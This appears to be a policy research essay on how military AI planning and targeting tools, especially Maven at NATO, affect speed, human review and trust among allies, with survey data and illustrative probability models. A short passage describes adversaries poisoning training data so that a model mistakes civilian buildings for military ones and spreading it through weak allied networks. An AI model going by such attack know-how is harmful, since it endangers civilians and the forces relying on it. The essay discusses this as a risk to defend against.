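Checking AI plans can cancel most of the time that AI saves. In DASH 2, the AI took 8 seconds to produce ten plans and people took 16 minutes to produce three, so the AI delivered its set of plans 120 times faster. If a planner then spent one minute checking each of the ten, the whole job would take just over ten minutes and be only about 1.6 times faster than the human process. If each check took more than 95 seconds, the staff would save no time, though they would have ten plans to choose from instead of three.

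If the staff checked only the plan it intended to use, it would be choosing among ten plans without knowing which of them work. The plan that looks best might do so because it ignores a difficulty such as cloud cover. The problem grows with the number of options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those were valid, the rate the Air Force reported for one tool, 90 of every 300 would be unusable.

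Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect something similar in the 72-hour cycle that the US military uses to plan air missions. One stage, which assigns aircraft to targets, now takes 12 to 18 hours. They estimate that software could do it in minutes, but that human review and revision would bring the total to a few hours. They add that a staff could use the time it saves on ammunition deliveries either to react faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. But they warn that leaders may underestimate how much time and how many people good judgment requires, and that officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it. The pace of US strikes on Iran suggests that a command may choose to react faster in wartime.

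### Who reports the results?

Most of these results come from people with a stake in them. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing whose squadron hosts the experiments. The companies keep the rights to the software they build and hope to sell it. Programme leaders also tend to measure what their superiors ask for. Probasco notes that the general who championed Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps judged its progress by targeting efficiency.

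The speed figures may still be accurate. Software can produce a list of plans faster than a tired crew, and the frankest remarks about the tools' faults came from officers inside the programmes. But having a stake in the outcome can influence which figures people report. Four of the Air Force's five experiments came with a speed figure, but only DASH 3 came with accuracy figures for both people and AI. Critics also select their evidence. Wilcox and Metcalf, arguing against handing staff work to AI, chose two exercises in which it went wrong.

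The experiments' design may also have made operators more alert than they would be in service. At MASH, the Air Force asked them to act as expert evaluators and look for flaws in the AI's reasoning, and programmers sat directly behind them to make corrections. A crew using the system on a night shift months later would not have been told to look for flaws and would have no programmers nearby to report them to.

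## How do allies decide together, and where does trust in AI enter?

In an alliance, most of the governments that act on an AI output never see it. An analyst in one country reads it, staff work it into an assessment, and the other governments receive the assessment. Whether they believe it depends largely on how much they trust the ally that sent it. Most of the evidence comes from NATO, whose 32 members now share a version of Maven. NATO's experience shows that allies can adopt a shared AI platform quickly, but it does not show what they would do with a disputed output in a crisis.

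### From a warning to a joint response

Suppose an American AI system detects missile launchers leaving their garrison near NATO's eastern border. US analysts accept the detection and warn the other allies, usually without sharing the evidence. Lin-Greenberg (2020) explains in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that governments often share only finished intelligence, such as a report or briefing, and leave out technical details that could reveal how they obtained it. Officials in Rome may learn that the launchers have moved without learning which sensor detected them, or that an AI system identified them first.

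The governments then consult. Any NATO member that feels threatened can call for talks under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty. Ambassadors meet in the North Atlantic Council while their governments compare the warning with their own intelligence. A country without satellites may have nothing to compare it with and can't tell how much of the warning a language model wrote. In the case of the Chinese ship, American commanders apparently didn't know that a chatbot was behind a report from their own military, and an ally would have had even less chance of finding out.

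The North Atlantic Council takes no votes and acts only if no member objects, so the evidence has to satisfy the ally that is hardest to convince. Even under Article 5, the mutual defence clause, each member chooses what action to take. NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies agreed the next day that the clause would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad, and they confirmed it on 2 October, after American officials had briefed them on classified evidence. The allies were relying on evidence that another government had selected, although AI was not involved.

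They also had three weeks. In November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, early press reports citing an American official blamed Russia. By the next day, NATO's secretary general had said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile was the likely cause. Waiting a day did the allies little harm, but a similar delay could do them great harm if launchers were about to fire.

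Even after governments agree on a response, national caveats limit what each country's forces may do. One government may forbid its pilots to strike near a town, while another allows it with a minister's approval. If software keeps track of these limits, every ally depends on it to apply them correctly. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, considers two allies that have different thresholds for permitting lethal actions but run one automated system that proposes them faster than people can review them. He argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making its machines work together but hasn't settled whose threshold governs or who is accountable.

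| Stage | What an ally has to accept | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | The launchers are real and have moved | The original images, and how often the model is wrong in such terrain |
| **Consultation** | Another government has read the movement correctly | Which parts of the assessment came from an AI |
| **Consensus** | The evidence is good enough for a joint response | How the system was tested, and what it failed |
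| **Caveats** | The software applies every country's limits correctly | The rules and data behind other countries' limits |
| **Action** | The target on the list is what its label says | The intelligence behind the label |

### How NATO adopted Maven

NATO finalised its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform*. Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* reports that NATO awarded the contract six months after setting out its requirements and didn't disclose the price. The customer was Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that the allies were arguing at the time over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

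In August 2025, selected staff at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which directs NATO exercises, trained to use the system (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). By March 2026 it was running at SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium, and at a joint command in Brunssum, the Netherlands. The joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start integrating it in April or May. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, told Janes (2026) that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

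Maven reached full operational capability at NATO on 22 June 2026, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). NATO's accreditation board also approved it for the alliance's classified network. The platform can run any AI model, including those from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). US Army Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, said in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the platform has more than 10,000 users.

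Security accreditation means that NATO considers the system safe for classified information, and full operational capability means that it meets the command's requirements. None of these milestones measures accuracy, so an ambassador could not use them to learn how often the system mistakes a lorry for a launcher.

The exercises reveal less about trust than their size suggests. About 550 people used Maven at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). In one exercise, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the centre used it to automate the script and the opposing force's responses. This automation is useful, but it doesn't show whether commanders would question Maven's advice.

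David told Forces News in November 2026 (*Melting the frozen middle*) that generals and admirals understand the need for these tools. He said the resistance comes from his own peers, the "frozen middle", who would rather stick with PowerPoint, and he called their thinking dangerous. Some of them may just dislike changing their habits, but others may have noticed faults in the tools, and the alliance would want to hear about those before trying to overcome the resistance.

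### Lin-Greenberg's argument, six years later

Lin-Greenberg, then a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote when Maven was still mainly a project for analysing drone video. He argued that AI would make it harder for allied forces to operate together, because some countries would have it and others wouldn't, and because it needs data that governments are reluctant to share. He thought leaders would also find it harder to reach joint decisions, because they would have less time, would doubt systems they couldn't understand, and would face adversaries using AI to turn them against one another. He acknowledged that allies had always had such problems, but expected AI to make them worse, especially in informal coalitions that lack NATO's treaty and institutions.

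#### Unequal capabilities

In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons, so a small number of allies carried out the campaign. Lin-Greenberg expected AI to divide allies in the same way, because the countries that had it would do more of the work and resent the rest. Public opinion could add to the division. In a survey he cites, 72 percent of Germans and 74 percent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Germany and South Korea host American troops, and their governments might refuse to let an ally use such weapons from their territory.

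Allies still differ in their AI capabilities. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, describes AI adoption among European members as uneven, and the United States as dominant in both military AI and the AI industry. NATO's purchase of Maven narrows part of the gap. Montenegro ranked low for AI readiness when Lin-Greenberg was writing, but a Montenegrin officer at a NATO headquarters can now use the same platform as an American colleague. The purchase doesn't give Montenegro engineers who could test the models, however. A country that once had no military AI may now have systems it can't evaluate, and would have to take the word of an ally or a supplier.

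#### Data that governments won't share

Finished reports are enough for a human reader, but developers need large numbers of raw images and signals to train a model. Lin-Greenberg points out that raw data can expose what a country's sensors can and can't detect. Governments also worry about who will receive shared intelligence and how they will use it. The United States held back information from South Vietnam for fear of communist sympathisers in the South Vietnamese military, and Turkey may have used intelligence meant for operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces instead.

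NATO has made quicker progress on the technical side than his account would suggest. Its task force connected 15 systems to Maven in under a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Countries can also attach rules to what they share. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, told AFCEA that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", a tag in the file can prevent it from accidentally entering the targeting workflow.

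The tag protects the country that shared the image, but it might also hide evidence. At Minab, satellite images showed the wall between the school and the naval base. If an ally had supplied such an image with that tag, the people choosing targets might never have seen it. Lubecke didn't say whether staff could still use a tagged image to rule a target out.

Lin-Greenberg's technical remedy involves a similar trade-off. Secure multiparty computation lets several countries feed secret data into one calculation and see only the result. Governments might share more data this way, because nobody else could inspect it. But an ally who doubted the result could not check what went into it.

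#### Less time to consult

NATO has had to speed up its decisions before. Until 1978, analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which would leave NATO leaders a week to choose a response. After the Soviet bloc modernised its forces, analysts cut these estimates to 14 days for the preparation and four days for NATO's decision. NATO responded by improving its communications, holding more alert exercises and giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures. Later, when it planned its missile defences, it considered letting lower-level commanders fire interceptors without waiting for approval, because ministers would have no time to meet.

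Lin-Greenberg expects AI to again shorten the time allies have to consult, both by revealing threats faster and by helping adversaries move faster. Suppose a joint response takes 24 hours, with 8 for staff work and 16 for talks between capitals. If AI cuts the staff work to one hour, the response still takes 17 hours, nearly all of it consultation. Commanders would then see diplomacy as the bottleneck, although the talks take no longer than before. But if the AI also detected the threat a day earlier, the allies would have more time to talk.

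When governments give a commander authority in advance, they still have to trust the commander and whatever software the commander will be using, but they have to do so before they know what the warning will be. An ally that agreed in peacetime because the system had performed well in exercises couldn't object to a particular output later, even if it had good reason to.

NATO still decides by consensus, and its version of Maven became fully operational only in June 2026, so no one has tested whether faster staff work would deprive governments of time to consult.

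#### Doubts about opaque systems

In 2019 the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command said he wasn't yet willing to rely on AI to analyse drone video. Lin-Greenberg expected such doubts to be harder to manage in an alliance, since trust in AI varies between countries as well as between officers. Armed forces have bought AI despite its opacity, as the spread of Maven shows. But agreeing to buy a platform is much easier than agreeing to act on one of its warnings, and so far NATO has had to agree only on the purchase.

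Allies also need reason to believe that their partners have tested their AI systems properly. In 2020 NATO had no agreed policy on military AI, and Hill warned in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that disagreement could hamper cooperation. NATO adopted an AI strategy the following year with six principles, including reliability and traceability. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* points out that the alliance has no way to enforce AI standards. ICDS argues that the second Trump administration has cast aside many of the concerns behind the strategy to adopt AI faster. A European government therefore can't infer from the six principles how an American system was tested, although this doesn't show that American systems are less reliable.

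#### Adversaries who sow mistrust

Allies fear that their partners will abandon them or drag them into a war they don't want. Lin-Greenberg argues that an adversary could play on both fears with deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings. A fake video might show a president questioning the alliance during a crisis. A fake order from a commander might also fool officers more easily in a multinational force, where they don't know one another's procedures well. In 2019 criminals cloned an energy executive's voice and tricked an employee into sending them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

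The best-known wartime fake, a March 2022 video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, failed, and he rebutted it almost at once. Two years later Russia caused far more trouble between allies with a genuine recording of German air force officers discussing missiles for Ukraine. These two cases can't establish how dangerous fakes are, because a successful one might never be discovered. But the allies' mistrust of one another has had little to do with AI, and the worries that now shape Europe's plans for military AI come mostly from real American policies.

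### Four uses and the obstacles to them

Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, are more hopeful about what AI can do for allies. Their September 2026 paper, *Coalition Operations*, examines four uses, with Maven as the main example.

The first is a common operating picture, a shared map of where forces are and what is happening. Coalition partners often have incompatible networks, and software that combines their data can build the picture faster and more reliably. The second is targeting. Staffs have tracked national caveats in what the study calls "enormous spreadsheets", and a platform that combines this information could show more quickly which ally is allowed to strike which targets.

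AI can also help officials decide which classified information they may release to which partner. CSIS lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among Maven's standard features. This use may matter most for trust, because it affects what allies can use to check everything else. The software may expose a source if it recommends releasing too much. If it recommends releasing too little, a partner receives a conclusion without the evidence it would need to spot a mistake, and probably never learns that the evidence exists.

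The fourth use is translation. Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in coalition operations, so even an imperfect translator could save lives. But the people using it can't check its output because they don't know the other language. If it turns "prepare to fire" into "fire", the mistake will look like a clear order. The simplest check is to have the receiving side repeat the order back, through a different translator if possible.

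Probasco, Mayo and Kahn conclude that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, follow different technical and security standards, and distrust both their partners and the technology. Some allied governments face a domestic backlash over contracts with American suppliers such as Palantir. US government actions against Anthropic have added to doubts that those suppliers are dependable, and uncertainty about American support has encouraged countries to seek their own "sovereign AI".

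Their accreditation figures support the point about bureaucracy. Security approval can take 18 months on American networks, while NATO's version of Maven got its first approval in six months and full approval in a year. This compares one quick case with what may be a slow one, but it suggests that much of the delay comes from procedure.

Political and technical obstacles are harder to separate when they involve trust. A government might reject an ally's AI for a political reason, such as voters' dislike of the supplier. It might also reject the AI because nobody will show it the test results, which is a technical reason even if the refusal to share them is political. Better diplomacy could help in both cases, but only a government with the second objection would also need to see the AI's error rate.

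NATO's success may also be hard to copy. *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (Mayo, Probasco and Kahn, 2026) recommends that Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand follow NATO's example. These countries have no joint command like NATO's to buy a system for them all, and Lin-Greenberg expected AI to cause more difficulty in looser partnerships like theirs.

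### Shared understanding or shared error?

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 couldn't see the wider air picture that other coalition units had. A common system might have saved the two airmen. It can also help allies decide together. If governments all see the same launchers on the same map, they can discuss what to do about them instead of whether they are there.

Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official responsible for digital strategy, goes further in The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*. He describes NATO operations as combining five domains (such as land, air and cyberspace), three levels of command and five levels of classification. That makes 75 combinations before counting the countries involved, and he says coordinating them in real time "is not possible" without AI. He may be right about the volume of data, but processing it quickly helps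 people understand a situation only if the picture is accurate, and CSIS warns that AI could just as easily add to the confusion.

A common picture also gives every ally the same mistakes. If officers from ten countries see the same false detection and none objects, their agreement may feel like strong confirmation, although it rests on a single source. Allies with separate systems would be much less likely to make the same mistake, but they would disagree more often.

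Suppose each system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the launchers have left their garrison, and is right 90 percent of the time:

| | One shared system | Three systems with independent errors | Three systems with some shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three allies get the right answer** | 90% | 73% | 81% |
| **All three get the same wrong answer** | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| **The allies get different answers** | Never | 27% | 14% |

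Allies that use independent AI systems make a unanimous mistake one-hundredth as often as allies that share one, but they start with conflicting answers more than a quarter of the time. If they have a day to investigate, they can use those disagreements to decide where to look, but if they need consensus in ten minutes, they may do nothing. In terms of the earlier rule on when to check, separate systems raise the chance of catching an error but also make delay more frequent.

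The last column assumes that the three systems share some data, and that in 5 percent of cases this data is bad enough to mislead all of them. Each system's own mistakes bring its total error rate to 10 percent. Adding more systems would barely reduce the 5 percent, since they would use the same bad data.

An adversary could deliberately plant bad data in an ally's network. Lin-Greenberg describes "data poisoning", in which an attacker inserts false or altered data so that, for example, a model mistakes a civilian building for a military one. Some allies protect their networks less well than others, so the attacker can target the weakest network and let the alliance pass the data on. Bad data could also spread by mistake. Before the Minab strike, the US Defense Intelligence Agency passed an outdated record to Central Command, which apparently failed to validate it, according to Defense One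 (2026). Both organisations were American and could have asked a third American agency for its maps, which an ally that received the same record might not have been allowed to see.

NATO could reduce the risk while keeping its common system. Its Maven can run models from several companies, so staff could ask two of them the same important question and investigate if the answers differed, as Hill and Blair propose for commanders. An outdated record would still lead both models to wrong answers.

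France planned to test its own AI-powered command system in a NATO exercise in June 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). NATO is also having the American company Anduril assess its own Lattice platform for air command (Defence24, *The digital brain of air operations*). More systems will make interoperability harder, but they might let allies check one system's output against another's. For example, a French system would be a useful check on the American warning about the launchers if it used French satellite images instead of the American ones.

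## What happens when allies trust the same output to different degrees?

Allies who all understand the same AI warning correctly can still reach opposite decisions if they trust it to different degrees. They may lose time, some may act without the others, or the doubters may defer to the ally that owns the system. A doubter may also keep the others from making a mistake.

Polls suggest that the publics of NATO countries differ little in their views of military AI, but much more in their views of the United States, which supplies much of it. Very little direct evidence shows whether officers from these countries trust the same output to different degrees, so the consequences mostly have to be inferred.

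### How far do allied publics differ?

Horowitz and Kahn ran their aircraft-identification experiment in nine countries, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. Their 2023 paper reports results only for all nine together, so we can't tell from it whether the British follow AI advice more than the French do. The results do limit how large the national differences can be, because country, age, education and the other factors in the main analysis together explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in whether people changed an answer after AI advice. Even if country accounted for all of that, the rate at which people changed answers in a typical country would be only about five percentage points above or below the overall rate of 23 percent.

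Recent polling gives separate figures for each country. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, carried out in January 2026. People rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). They also rated how far they trusted the United States to behave responsibly in the world. These are the averages for the seven NATO members in the survey:

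| | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Trust in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finland** | 4.93 | 4.22 | 2.92 |
| **France** | 5.03 | 4.42 | 2.76 |
| **Germany** | 4.92 | 4.15 | 2.61 |
| **Italy** | 5.04 | 4.65 | 3.01 |
| **Spain** | 5.22 | 4.87 | 3.07 |
| **United Kingdom** | 4.67 | 3.89 | 2.92 |
| **United States** | 4.85 | 4.31 | 4.64 |

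Americans were slightly less comfortable with AI that identifies targets than people in every other country surveyed except Britain. Americans and Europeans differed far more in how they rated the United States. Americans gave their own country 4.64, while no European public gave it more than 3.07.

Only about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI across the nine countries was between countries. The rest was between people within the same country. Trust in the United States also had little to do with support for military AI. In Britain, each extra point of trust went with only 0.04 points more support, and Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link in the other five European countries.

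These figures are only a rough guide to how people would react to an American warning. The questions didn't specify who had built or operated the AI, and a person can think it appropriate to use AI to identify targets but still doubt a particular result. People in different countries may also use the seven-point scale differently. Between 15 and 29 percent of respondents in the seven NATO countries gave no rating for AI that identifies targets.

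The survey also left out Turkey, Japan and South Korea, where opinion may differ more from the American average. Polling from around 2022 found that general trust in AI was quite high in Turkey and India and quite low in Japan and the traditional NATO allies, according to The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility*.

Other polls measure trust in governments or companies, not whether Europeans think American software is accurate. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers trust in the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. About half of respondents across 25 countries trusted the EU, and fewer trusted the United States or China, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Large majorities in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU, but Greeks and Italians were much more sceptical.

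### Officers and governments

Voters can limit what a government buys or which operations it joins, but officers will read the warning. Officers may think quite differently from voters, and there is less evidence about their views.

The senior American officers Lushenko surveyed trusted a hypothetical AI system about equally whether the other country using it was an ally, a partner or an adversary. If they judge real systems the same way, they won't treat an ally's decision to adopt a system as evidence that it works. British officers in the study by Miron and colleagues weighed similar considerations, but that doesn't mean they would trust an output equally. Two officers may both care about accuracy while one demands 95 percent and the other accepts 80. Lushenko writes that researchers lack evidence on how cultural differences affect military trust in AI.

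Allied governments' policies on autonomous weapons can differ more than their publics' opinions. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to seek an international ban, as Oktenli points out. American policy permits such weapons if people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that official guidance describes as deliberately flexible. Yet the German and American publics gave almost the same rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units on its own (4.15 and 4.31). Policies can also change faster than opinion, and the coalition that made the German promise left office in 2025.

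### Distrust of the supplier

The backlash against American suppliers that CSET describes extends from Palantir to the makers of generative AI. A dispute with Anthropic over limits the company wanted to place on military uses of its models added to doubts about these suppliers. Some governments now want "sovereign AI", systems under their own control.

Europeans would struggle to replace Palantir's Maven soon. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces, told POLITICO that Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir's technology (*Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*, The European Conservative).

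A government may object to Palantir because its voters dislike the company, because it worries about its data, or because Washington might cut off the service. These can be good reasons not to sign a contract, but they are not reasons to doubt that a missile launcher the company's software identifies in a satellite image is real.

Sometimes, however, distrust of a supplier is a reason to doubt its outputs. If a dispute between Washington and a company leads to a sudden change of model, what the allies learned about when the old model fails may not apply to the new one. NATO can run models from several companies, which would keep the service going, but operators would still have to learn the new model's weaknesses. An ally might also suspect that the system's owner passes on only the outputs that support its own policy. The ally would then have reason to doubt the selection, even if each output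 were accurate.

People often keep using technology from a supplier they distrust. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. In the poll, 19 percent of non-Americans said they didn't trust American models, but most of that group still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Asking a chatbot for help is very different from mobilising an army, but a commander with no other system may also use one they distrust.

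The same poll found that people trusted models from their own country most, and more than three-quarters wanted their data kept there. If officials feel the same way, sovereign AI could make each ally trust its own system more and anyone else's less. When allies use separate systems, comparing their outputs can reveal errors, as shown earlier, but only if governments are prepared to accept a foreign system's output when it contradicts their own.

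### An example with three allies

Suppose an American AI system reports an 85 percent chance of an imminent attack. Before seeing the report, three allies each put the chance at 20 percent. Each will mobilise only if its estimate rises above 70 percent. The allies differ only in *w*, the weight they give the report:

estimate = *w* × 85% + (1 − *w*) × 20%

All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

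| | Trusting ally | Undecided ally | Sceptical ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight given to the AI report** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Estimate after the report** | 78.5% | 52.5% | 26.5% |
| **Estimate after independent evidence of an attack** | 97% | 92% | 78% |
| **Estimate after equally strong evidence against one** | 27% | 10% | 3% |

After the AI report, only the trusting ally is ready to mobilise. Some hours later, another country's satellite photographs field hospitals going up near the border. Suppose this is ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't, so that it multiplies each ally's odds of an attack by ten. The undecided ally's estimate then rises from 52.5 percent, or odds of about 1.1 to 1, to 92 percent, or about 11 to 1. All three allies are now above 70 percent and can act together, though later than the trusting ally wanted.

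Even if the AI system had claimed to be certain of an attack, the undecided ally's estimate would have risen only to 60 percent and the sceptical ally's to 28 percent. An ally has to give the 85 percent report a weight of at least 0.77 to act on it alone. Allies that give it less weight need a second source. The undecided ally needs evidence about twice as likely to appear if there is an attack as if there is not, and the sceptical ally needs evidence about six and a half times as likely.

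If the AI system had already taken the field hospitals into account, the allies would still reach 97, 92 and 78 percent, but their agreement would not be based on new evidence.

The right weight depends on how often such reports are correct. If half of all reports giving an 85 percent chance were right, an ally should put the chance at about 50 percent, and the undecided ally would be nearly correct. If 85 percent were right, the trusting ally would be closest. But real attacks are too rare to show how often the reports are right, so the three governments could all reasonably keep their different weights.

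Allies can also disagree when they trust the report equally. Suppose all three give it a weight of 0.9 and arrive at 78.5 percent. A country on the adversary's border might mobilise at 60 percent because it would suffer most from a surprise attack, while a distant ally might wait for 90 percent. Better information about the system's accuracy would not resolve this disagreement, though to outsiders it would look like a dispute about AI.

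### Delay

NATO's consensus rule makes even small differences in trust matter. If each of 32 governments had a 95 percent chance of being convinced by a true warning, and they decided independently, all 32 would be convinced only about 19 percent of the time. Governments persuade one another, so the actual figure should be higher, but persuasion takes time.

Allies with different levels of trust also disagree about whether to wait. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of errors. Under the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, the trusting ally should wait only if delay would do less than about 22 percent as much harm as mobilising over a false warning. The limit rises to about 72 percent for the undecided ally and 222 percent for the sceptical ally.

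If delay would do half as much harm as a false alarm, the trusting ally should therefore act at once and the other two should wait. All three would have applied the rule correctly. When they meet to decide how to respond, they could easily end up arguing about whether they have time to consult each other.

### Action by a few

The ally that trusts the output more could put its forces on alert while the others are still consulting, and the adversary might take this as a decision by the whole alliance. The sceptical ally would then be at risk of retaliation for a move it had opposed, especially if those forces were based on its territory.

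A larger alliance is also more likely to include a government that believes a false warning. If each of 32 governments independently had a 5 percent chance of believing one strongly enough to act, the chance that at least one would is about 81 percent. The real danger is smaller, because few members could do much alone and most would first ask the others. But the calculation shows why a consensus rule doesn't prevent mistakes by individual members.

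Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the output. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether they should. In the paper's hypothetical example, intelligence has traced a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths to a compound in a crowded area. A strike might be lawful and still split the coalition or turn local people against it.

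Allies could agree that the AI has identified the right man but disagree about killing him. The National Interest notes that coalition members often discover such disagreements only once shooting begins, and that domestic politics frequently determine what each country is willing to contribute. An officer who assures a reluctant ally that the system is 95 percent accurate may not address the ally's objection, which may be to the killing itself.

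### Pressure to defer

An ally that doubts an output may still go along with the system's owner, because the owner has the original evidence and probably most of the forces needed for a response. NATO also depends on an American company's software. A small country might reasonably fear that blocking a response would mean getting less help later. An adversary could add to that fear with the kind of fakes described in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*.

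Deferring to the ally that developed the system is sometimes sensible, because that ally should know more than anyone else about where the system fails. If the developer shares bad test results as readily as good ones, its confidence is useful evidence. But a developer that wants a joint response has a reason to emphasise the good results, and an ally that has never seen the tests can't easily tell whether the developer has done so.

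Deference is dangerous when other allies mistake it for agreement. Suppose the undecided ally still puts the chance of an attack at 52.5 percent but votes to mobilise to stay on good terms with the United States. The trusting ally now has a supporter and may feel more certain, although it has learned nothing new about the adversary. If the sceptical ally then gives in because it is outnumbered, all three governments will have backed a response that only one of them thought the evidence justified.

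A junior officer from a small country may similarly hesitate to challenge an American general about an American system when both work in the same headquarters. But the officer might defer to a superior about anything, so it would be hard to tell how much the AI had contributed to the hesitation.

### When the sceptic is useful

A sceptical ally that asks for a delay can keep a trusting ally from mobilising against an attack that probably isn't coming. In the last row of the table, if the others agree to wait and the satellite finds strong evidence against an attack, the trusting ally's estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 78.5 to 27 percent.

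A sceptical ally is useful because its doubts lead somebody to look for new evidence. It doesn't need to be better than the others at judging AI, but it does have to be willing to change its mind, because an objection that no evidence could settle only causes delay. An ally that says which evidence would convince it tells the others what to look for.

Two disputes that were not about AI show that neither doubters nor believers are always right. In 2003, the American case for invading Iraq did not persuade France and Germany, and investigators later found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction there. In early 2022, the United States and Britain warned that Russia was about to launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. French and German officials were more doubtful, but Russia did invade. A government that had learned from Iraq to discount American warnings would have been wrong about Ukraine.

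### Whose threshold governs a shared system?

So far, each ally has made its own decision, but a shared system could force them to settle on one rule. Oktenli imagines three allies on one network that have different rules for using force. One requires a person to authorise every attack, another lets machines attack within an area approved in advance, and the third treats the same attack as self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. It is unclear whose rule would apply if the network identified and attacked a target in seconds.

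Oktenli worries that the most permissive ally's rule will apply by default. A cautious government might learn afterwards that its radar had guided a strike its own law would have forbidden. It would also be unclear who was responsible. Oktenli lists three candidates: the country whose weapon fired, the country whose sensors found the target, and the commander who configured the network. NATO's principles for responsible AI don't settle which one is responsible.

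Oktenli argues that a coalition can't rely on its commander to settle these differences, because the systems are meant to work faster than a commander can. NATO's targeting procedure has several points at which a commander makes a decision, and an autonomous system gains much of its speed by skipping them.

This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for AI advice. When Maven suggests a target and a person has to approve it, a national officer can still refuse to take part. Oktenli says the problem is not yet a live crisis. But the difference between advice and autonomy shrinks if officers approve targets too quickly for anyone to consult another country's rules.

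Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold in a form the software can read, and that the system apply the strictest one and record which it used. This would protect a cautious ally from taking part in a strike it had forbidden, but it would also let that ally restrict everyone else's forces. If a missile were seconds from a ship, the crew could die while the system waited for a human decision that one member required. The allies might need a separate rule for immediate self-defence, and would then have to agree on what counts as self-defence.

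Agreeing on a numerical threshold would not remove the disagreement either, because the allies could still differ on whether the situation had reached it. Suppose all three allies in the example set the software to recommend mobilisation at 70 percent. The software's own estimate is 85 percent, so it would recommend mobilisation. But the undecided and sceptical allies meant 70 percent by their own estimates, and no AI score alone could raise those estimates that far.

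Allies also lack a shared vocabulary for these rules. Expert bodies in NATO have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. A wider international agreement also looks difficult. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a study of six governments' attitudes, argues that multilateral agreements have lost influence over states and that military AI has become another area of strategic competition.

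### The missing experiment

The multinational trials described so far provide almost no direct evidence of how a mixed-nationality team handles an output its members trust to different degrees. American, Canadian and British battle managers used AI tools in the Air Force's experiments, but the published results don't compare them by nationality. The attachés from 12 NATO countries in the George Mason game faced an AI adversary rather than an AI adviser. Horowitz and Kahn tested people from nine countries, but each person worked alone.

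Accounts of coalition trials often mention trust without measuring it. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of one trial describes AI that cut battle planning from minutes to seconds, and lists building trust among the benefits. It gives no figures on how much anyone trusted the AI or whether that trust was justified.

With Maven in its headquarters and exercises, NATO now has good opportunities to collect this evidence. Researchers could give officers from several countries the same AI warning and ask each of them to estimate the chance of an attack before and after reading it. The weight an officer gave the warning would be:

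*w* = (estimate after − estimate before) ÷ (AI's estimate − estimate before)

An officer who raised a probability estimate from 20 to 46 percent after reading a warning that put it at 85 percent would have given the warning a weight of 0.4. If the researchers told some officers that the system was American and others that it was their own country's, they could separate distrust of the supplier from distrust of the output. They would also have to vary whether the warning was correct, because a low weight is a mistake only if the warning deserved a higher one.

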